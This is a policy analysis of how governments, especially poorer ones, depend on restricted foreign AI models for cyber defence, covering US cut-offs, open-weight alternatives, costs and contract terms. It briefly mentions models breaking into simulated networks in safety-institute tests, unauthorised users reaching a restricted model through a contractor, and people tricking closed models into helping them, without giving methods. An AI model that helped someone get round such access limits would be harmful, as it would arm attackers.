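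OpenAI offered foreign governments access sooner than Anthropic did. It offered its restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders and the European Commission. According to Mondo Visione's *OpenAI* (2026), it also offered the model to some Japanese financial institutions, under a memorandum and in coordination with the US government. ENISA received GPT-5.6-Cyber later, then GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September. Mythos reached ENISA five months after Anthropic first announced it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison slightly favours OpenAI, because Anthropic had never put Mythos on general release.

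Access to OpenAI's models, like access to Anthropic's, depends on the US government. When the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in late June, the company released the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. The request was not based on any published rule. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order of 2 June describes the framework as voluntary and says it is not licensing. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Foreign buyers therefore can't read the rules under which they might lose access to a model.

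By contrast, anyone can download Kimi, a family of Chinese open-weight models, without vetting. Prakash cites a study in which a group of Kimi agents found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, but criminals can download the models too. Katayama said that Japan would have to weigh the risk of misuse if Chinese open-source tools of this kind appeared.

The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 has an agent that reportedly found about 1,000 vulnerabilities, but Pradhan gives no terms for foreign buyers. A ministry in another country that used such a service would also have to consider China's rule on reporting new flaws to the state.

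| Route, December 2026 | Who can use it | What the user gets | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos, directly | Organisations that Anthropic vets | The model, for defensive work | Anthropic or the US government |
| Mythos inside a security product | Paying business customers | Flaws and suggested patches | Anthropic, the product's seller or the US government |
| OpenAI's restricted cyber models | Verified defenders and some foreign bodies | The model, on agreed terms | OpenAI or the US government |
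| Chinese open-weight models | Anyone with suitable machines | A copy of the model | Nobody, once downloaded; the developer can withhold new versions |

### How much the outsiders lose

Supporters of restricted access say that it protects even people who never get the model, because a ministry without Mythos is safer if the gang attacking it doesn't have Mythos either. On 2 June Anthropic expected other companies to have models of similar strength within six to twelve months, so the aim was to give defenders a head start. The forecast proved correct. On 1 December Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

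The restrictions were imperfect from the start. Pradhan describes how a few unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Security companies also reproduced many of the published findings with cheaper public models. Those models were less accurate, however, and did not match Mythos's ability to turn a flaw into a working attack unaided, the ability that attackers with few skills need most.

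James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, argues that the major intelligence services have probably had such abilities for years and that the most advanced criminals could match some of them. Tools like Mythos would mainly benefit everyone else, including less skilled criminals. Lewis offers this to calm fears about Mythos, but it also supports restriction. A poorly defended state can do little about Russian or Chinese intelligence with or without the model. It has more to fear from a sudden increase in the number of competent thieves, so keeping the tools from criminals for some months has some value.

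A second argument is that outsiders also receive the fixes. Most governments run the same browsers and operating systems as Glasswing's members, and the fixes reach them through ordinary updates, as Firefox's did. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and any user can install the fix.

The repairs help only those who install them. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and many of its Indian victims had outdated or unpatched machines. Prakash argues that most successful attacks use known flaws. If so, a country that patches slowly gains little from a model that finds new flaws. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck.

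A hypothetical example compares access to Mythos with faster patching. Suppose a ministry's systems contain 1,000 undiscovered flaws, 800 in shared software and 200 in programs written for the ministry. Glasswing's members find and fix half of the flaws in the shared software, and the ministry installs 40 per cent of the fixes, which removes 160 flaws. With Mythos, the ministry could also find half of the flaws in its own programs and repair 40 per cent of those, removing another 40 for a total of 200. Without Mythos, it would remove 320 flaws if it installed 80 per cent of the fixes it receives.

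With these assumptions, doubling the rate of patching does more good than access whenever more than half the flaws are in shared software. For Indian banks, the share may be less than half. Pradhan explains that they have built layers of specialised software around old central systems, and no outsider will fix that code for them. The calculation also assumes all flaws are equally dangerous, although one in a payment system may matter more than a hundred in a word processor.

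Known flaws may become more dangerous as well. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it. On 22 May, before any of them had access to Mythos, Japan's Financial Services Agency asked the financial institutions it supervises to take short-term measures. A regulator in a poor country could make the same request now, though its banks would need staff to act on it.

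Prakash's charge of self-serving hype has held up less well than his warning about revocation. Mozilla's hundreds of repairs were real, and the British results in December concern a rival's model. Anthropic does gain, however, when governments fear what its product can do, and Lewis also suspects a publicity campaign.

### A cut-off of eighteen days

The order showed that a provider's home government can cut off a defensive service to foreign customers within hours, without warning, even when they have done nothing wrong. Before June 2026, this was an inference from sanctions law. It also showed that good relations with Washington offer limited protection. Japan had negotiated its access directly with the US Treasury and lost that access ten days after announcing it.

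The damage from the restrictions is harder to see. In the worked bargain a cut-off cost 60 a year, so one of 18 days would cost about 3 and one of 90 days about 15. Both are well below the 45 a year that the imported service saved when it worked and its supplier demanded nothing. These figures probably overstate the harm of losing a model that finds software flaws. The patches already installed keep working, so the ministry loses only the repairs it would have made in those weeks, whereas losing a monitoring service can let intruders in the same night.

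The users had also had little time to become dependent. On 2 June Katayama could not say when Japanese banks would begin actual work with the model, and Mythos 5 was three days old when the order arrived. Camille Stewart Gloster, an American security adviser, told Bloomberg Government that the halt would cut short early experimentation. That is a smaller loss than a bank would suffer if it had dismissed its own analysts after years of relying on the tool. In Keohane and Nye's terms, we can learn a little about sensitivity from the episode and almost nothing about vulnerability, because nobody had to adjust for long.

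Japan had access to American substitutes. By 24 June its three largest banks could use CodeMender, a Google tool that finds and repairs software flaws, and OpenAI's service was already available. Katayama said at the Financial Services Agency that day that Google could keep the banks' source code in Japan and would neither store their data nor train on it, while some other companies' terms allowed temporary storage. Competition among American firms therefore improved the terms on data, but it did not protect Japan from US government restrictions. On 26 June OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The bargaining model predicts this outcome when two suppliers are under one government.

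Few importers seem to have left. Some European lawmakers called the American power to restrict access a "kill switch", but ENISA went on negotiating for the model. TCS has a partnership to supply Claude to 50,000 of its staff. Customers may have thought the interruption trivial, or they may have had no better alternative. A separate Chatham House comment, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), calls American policy volatile. That volatility should in time push buyers towards a reserve supplier, but a reserve takes more than a few months to build, and governments rarely announce one until it works.

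## Alternatives to dependence: open models, pooled services and contract terms

Before paying for a reserve supplier, a buyer needs to know how much worse the reserve would be. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. It combines this premium with the speed of progress at the frontier to describe four possible worlds.

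### Four futures and who loses in each

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few companies build systems that nobody else can copy, partly because the companies learn to prevent distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the motive and the power to restrict the best models. Winter-Levy sees the June 2026 order as the beginning of such a regime.

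The table places the other three scenarios based on what their names suggest. Its last two columns are inferences about how the scheme applies to defence.

| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Who gains | Who loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The United States, and states whose factories or materials it needs | States with nothing it needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Close allies in the upper tier | Everyone in the lower tiers, though they have time to bargain |
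| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | States that can install new tools within weeks | States with few engineers, because attackers get the same tools |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Almost any state with a competent ministry | Suppliers who hoped to charge for exclusivity |

For Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy advises countries to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also includes specialising in one part of that chain among its four strategies. The Netherlands and South Korea can do this, but a technologically weak state usually can't. Transform or Die may be nearly as bad for such a state, which could get cheap models but still lack the engineers to use them.

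Experts disagree about how many actors will be able to build frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports the views of more than 350 foreign policy specialists on the year 2035. About 46 per cent expected only two or three such actors, and 54 per cent expected dozens. Only 10 per cent answered near the middle of the scale, so the average answer would describe a future that few of them expect.

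*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a different set of four futures, based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Companies that sell chips and computing power do well in all four, so a state with free models would still depend on hardware suppliers. Gahntz advises governments to favour measures that help in nearly every future, such as making it cheaper to change cloud supplier.

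### How far open-weight models lag

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber security by having models attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's restricted model from June. The two did about equally well on three new ranges. Moonshot released its model in October and published the parameters in November, so the lag was about five months. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

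Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure using a different index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best open model on that index was GLM-5.3, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai.

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview, and open models lag by about as long. In that time, frontier models went from beating AISI's small test network to breaking into a hardened one with no deliberately planted way in, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range.

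If open-weight models continue to lag closed ones by four to seven months, one as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra should appear between January and April 2027. Criminals will be able to download it on the same day as a ministry. A ministry that uses it would have the same tools as ordinary gangs, and would trail only intelligence agencies and people who trick a closed model into helping them.

The same tools give attackers and defenders different results, because an attacker needs only one way in. The cyber ranges also test attacking. A model that breaks in well is probably good at finding flaws to repair, but its score doesn't measure how well it separates real alarms from false ones.

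The analyst Anton Leicht is less hopeful, arguing in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that safety from AI-powered threats depends on access to the best foreign defences. The measured lag supports this for a country whose systems Russian or Chinese intelligence wants to break into, but much less for one whose main problem is fraud.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that it is critical to identify which tasks need frontier models and which can use "good enough" AI. Content moderation probably belongs mostly among the tasks that can use "good enough" AI. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months such models lag the frontier at moderation, and the figure might mean little because training data in the right language has mattered so much. For example, a model trained for Nigeria easily beat Google's Perspective on Nigerian tweets. Perspective isn't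 a frontier model, however, so the comparison shows the value of local data but doesn't rule out an advantage for frontier models.

### Running a model at home

Running a model takes far less computing than training one. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 13 chips, or in practice two machines with eight chips each.

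Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) put the peak demand of one such machine at 10.2 kilowatts in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. A data centre in a hot climate may use 1.8 times as much power as its computers do, so two machines would draw about 37 kilowatts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about 48,000 dollars a year. If each machine cost 300,000 dollars and lasted four years, the machines and their electricity would together cost about 200,000 dollars a year, whereas the rescue of Costa Rica's oil company cost 500,000 dollars.

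Two machines could review a ministry's code or investigate suspicious alerts, but they could not read every log a government produces. Staff would cost extra. A scam filter needs much less hardware.

In the worked bargain, a fallback that stopped 60 per cent of attacks during a cut-off, instead of 20 per cent, would reduce the loss from 60 to 20. With a one-in-ten chance of a cut-off each year, the fallback would be worth up to 4 a year, nearly as much as the imported service costs.

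A national computing centre takes substantial resources to run. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 chips would need up to 2.35 megawatts. It would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid, 1,964 on Kenya's and 412 on Sweden's. With evaporative cooling in the United Arab Emirates, it would use 34.3 million litres of water a year, enough to meet the needs of only about 940 people. Electricity is probably the harder problem, because a monitoring centre is useless if the attack it should be monitoring cuts its power. Syed and colleagues recommend using small models and adapting existing ones rather than training new ones from scratch.

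### Whose open models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that developers have published more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google's models come second with 83,000.

Munga sees the choice of base model as a choice of product, not country. Sunflower, a Ugandan model for several languages, is built on China's Qwen 3. For newer work, its developer turned to Gemma, Google's open-weight models, because the smaller versions need less computing power, can run on phones and handle speech, which helps people who cannot read. A small African developer could therefore switch from a Chinese to an American base without asking anyone's permission. Sunflower still uses Qwen, however, so the case offers little evidence of what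 it would cost to move a finished system.

Chatham House judges foreign open models significantly better than foreign proprietary ones for countries that want AI to serve the public interest, but still counts them as a dependence. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but if Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai stopped publishing their parameters and nobody replaced them, open models would fall another month behind the best proprietary ones every month. The gap could also grow if American companies managed to prevent distillation, as in the Chokepoint World scenario.

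A small state can supplement its own tests of these models with other governments' results. In July the British and American governments published a joint assessment of an earlier version, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Such results are free to read, though neither government is a neutral judge of Chinese products.

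### South Korea's cyber model

South Korea chose to develop its own model after the American order. On 16 July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a model specialised in cyber security by the end of the year, which Korean developers would build by training the country's existing national models on security data (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). Analysts doubted the longer-term plan for a model that competes with the world's best, because South Korea trails in AI software, computing capacity and experience of large-scale training.

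The smaller plan is realistic because South Korea already has AI developers. Brookings cites a count of notable AI models in 2025 that lists 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Korean models are not as good as the best American or Chinese ones.

A Korean model could process the government's code and logs without sending them abroad, and no foreign government or company could switch it off. Its performance is still unknown. If its base model is weaker than Kimi, training Kimi on the same security data would probably produce a better tool, and South Korea would be giving up performance for independence from Chinese developers. That trade-off might be sensible for a country that expects trouble with Beijing. Testing both models on the same cyber ranges would show how much performance it would give up.

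National models still need foreign chips. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Brookings considers it exposed to American jurisdiction. The remedies Brookings proposes include stockpiling chips and keeping open-weight models as a fallback.

Building frontier models is far more expensive. In an interview that Reed presents on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own for about 500 billion dollars over four years. That is 125 billion a year, while five American companies expect to invest more than 700 billion in 2026. According to Brookings, the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions in total. A technologically weak state could join such a project only as a customer, and would then depend on the group.

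### Sharing staff and buying together

Pooling helps most when states are short of staff. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once holidays and illness are included. Ten small states that each want one analyst on duty at all times therefore need about 50 people, while a shared centre with three on duty needs about 15. Something like this already happens informally. About forty countries seem to rely on a response team based elsewhere, and the Dominican Republic has blocked attacks thanks to warnings from Costa Rica.

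A shared centre is bound by the law of the country that hosts it. Members must also reveal their weaknesses to their neighbours, who may be more likely to spy on them than a distant power. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours partnerships built on trust and complementary strengths. Small groups would make trust easier to manage but would save less.

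Chatham House argued for coordination on 3 June 2026. It conceded that aligning with a great power has merits, since the next leap in cyber capability will probably come from the United States or China. But it argued that alignment does not guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis, and that hosting a great power's data centres does little for a country's cyber defence. Nine days later, Japan, one of the closest US allies, lost access to Mythos.

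Chatham House proposes that middle powers share warnings, support cross-border rapid response teams, and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. The bloc would have leverage because companies want to keep their customers' trust and avoid system-wide disruption. However, it would be negotiating with the companies, and it was the Commerce Department that stopped Mythos. Much of this is still a proposal, and in October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help advance it.

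Shared purchasing needs less trust. Suppose it costs a vendor 2 million dollars to adapt a filter to a regional language and open it to inspection. The vendor would have little reason to do this for one ministry paying 200,000 a year, but fifteen ministries paying that much would cover the cost in the first year. *Is procurement the missing piece of the digital sovereignty puzzle?* (Nighat and Patil, 2026) cites a proposal for India, Brazil and countries in southern Africa to write common purchasing guidance.

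India also supplies software to other countries. Namibia licensed India's mobile payment system in 2024, and six African countries have adopted parts of the wider set of public software that India promotes. None of this is a defensive AI service, but it gives those countries some experience of a supplier that answers to neither Washington nor Beijing.

### Which contract terms survive a cut-off

Nighat and Patil argue that a state has the most control before it signs a contract, because regulation comes after the state is already dependent. South Africa put a public service with 13 million users on Meta's WhatsApp, then found during the pandemic that Meta could threaten to remove the service.

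A large order does not guarantee good terms. India is negotiating to buy 114 French Rafale fighters for about 30 billion euros, and France has refused to share the source code that would let Indian engineers add Indian systems on their own. Nighat and Patil attribute the refusal to France's fear of losing leverage over Egypt, Qatar and Indonesia, which also fly the jet. An AI vendor with many government customers has a similar reason to refuse any one of them that kind of access.

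The timing of a supplier's obligations matters as much as their wording. A continuity clause may require ninety days' notice, but the June order took effect within hours, and a company will obey its government over a customer's contract. The state does keep whatever it already has, such as its encryption keys, a usable copy of its data, or staff who understand the system. It can also ask for escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it if the supplier stops the service. The third party has to be outside the reach of the supplier's government, or the same order could block the release.

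| Term | Closest known example | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several suppliers | Japan's largest banks could use Google's and OpenAI's tools while Mythos was unavailable | All three suppliers are American |
| Customer holds the keys | Microsoft offers this in its Sovereign Public Cloud | The company can still stop the service |
| No remote access for the supplier | Malta's project director said Huawei would have no direct access | Someone local must be able to repair the system |
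| Continuity | Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight suspension orders in Europe | They may lose, and the promise covers only Europe |
| Plan for moving to another supplier | The EU's proposed cloud law would require one from level 2 | Not yet in force |
| Audit of the code | The same proposal; India failed to get the Rafale's code | Few states have people who could do the audit |
| Trained local staff | Costa Rica's team of 21, built up with foreign aid | The state must go on paying their salaries |

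Most of the buyers in the table are rich or belong to the European Union. India is neither, and it did not get the code even with a very large order. Costa Rica got its trained staff through an aid programme, not by bargaining over a contract. There seems to be no public example of a technologically weak state winning the right to audit a defensive AI service, or a tested plan for leaving one. Ministries seldom publish such contracts, so some states may have won better terms than outsiders know.

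Ordinary customers could get Malta's limits and Microsoft's keys without much pressure, so a poor state's best chance is probably to ask for terms that the supplier already gives other customers.

### What Washington and Beijing ask for

Under its AI Action Plan, the United States aims to export the full range of American AI technology to partner countries. American models usually run on their developers' servers, so buyers get the strongest tools but can be cut off from them. Munga thinks the plan overlooks that African developers want models they can afford and adapt.

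The United States also leads Pax Silica, an agreement on secure supply chains for AI with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would make signing the agreement incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 founding members. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter, so it is evidence of what some officials want, not of a settled condition for signing.

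The draft never names China, and Brookings worries that the draft's wording could cover cooperation among middle powers that is unrelated to it. A regional pool that bought its own defensive tools might count as "duplicative". The poorest members would find it hardest to resist a demand to leave.

China's cheapest offer, an open-weight model, requires no negotiation. Its larger packages have conditions, such as loans that can be spent only on Chinese equipment. The cooperation organisation does not seem to demand exclusivity, since Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica, but that could change as the organisation grows.

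| | American offer | Chinese offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the state gets | The strongest models, mostly hosted abroad; chips and data centres | Free open-weight models; cheap equipment, often with loans |
| What it gives, on the evidence so far | Limits on Chinese suppliers, as in Costa Rica and the Emirates; perhaps exclusivity | Purchases from Chinese firms; access for their technicians |
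| Main danger | A cut-off | Spying, and an end to new open models |

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* finds that neither power has decided what winning the AI race would mean, because each is divided internally. If so, either may make new demands of a buyer after the contract is signed.

A state will not give up more for a hosted American model than that model's advantage over a free one is worth to it, which limits how much the American side can ask. For scam filtering the advantage may be close to nothing, so a ministry that accepts political conditions for a filter is probably giving up too much. For finding flaws in a payment system, the advantage could be large this year and small by next summer. This favours short contracts, especially when free models lag by only a few months.

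### The case for accepting dependence

Most poor governments cannot pay for an AI industry. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) notes that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. It describes adopting AI as an opportunity still open to these countries. Belli's *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026) also treats self-sufficiency as impossible for most countries.

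RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that rapid progress will frustrate attempts at autonomy, and that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow. A state that pays for its own frontier model could then end up with an obsolete one.

Going without imported tools while building a local alternative also costs money. African countries reported cybercrime losses of 484 million dollars for 2025. If imported tools could have prevented a fifth of those losses, a three-year wait would cost about 290 million dollars. Actual losses are surely higher than reported ones.

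Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues against tying European industry to American AI companies in return for access, and predicts that doing so would only deepen those companies' hold on Europe. The warning applies most strongly to Europe, which has companies, money and a market to lose. Vanuatu, which has no AI industry to capture, instead risks a temporary import becoming permanent, because finance ministers are unlikely to want to pay to replace a service that works.

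The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that middle powers should compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies instead of building it. Its reason is that middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies, which it says the least developed countries lack. Importing and adapting AI suits a poor state's budget, but the poorest states may not have the skills to do it.

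Belli's definition of AI sovereignty includes the ability to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and understanding is the cheapest of the three. A ministry could keep two or three engineers who know how its imported filter behaves. Twice a year, they could replace it with an open-weight model for a day on part of the network. The ministry would learn how much fraud gets through, how long the change takes and which staff can manage it, before a supplier or a foreign government forces it to switch.
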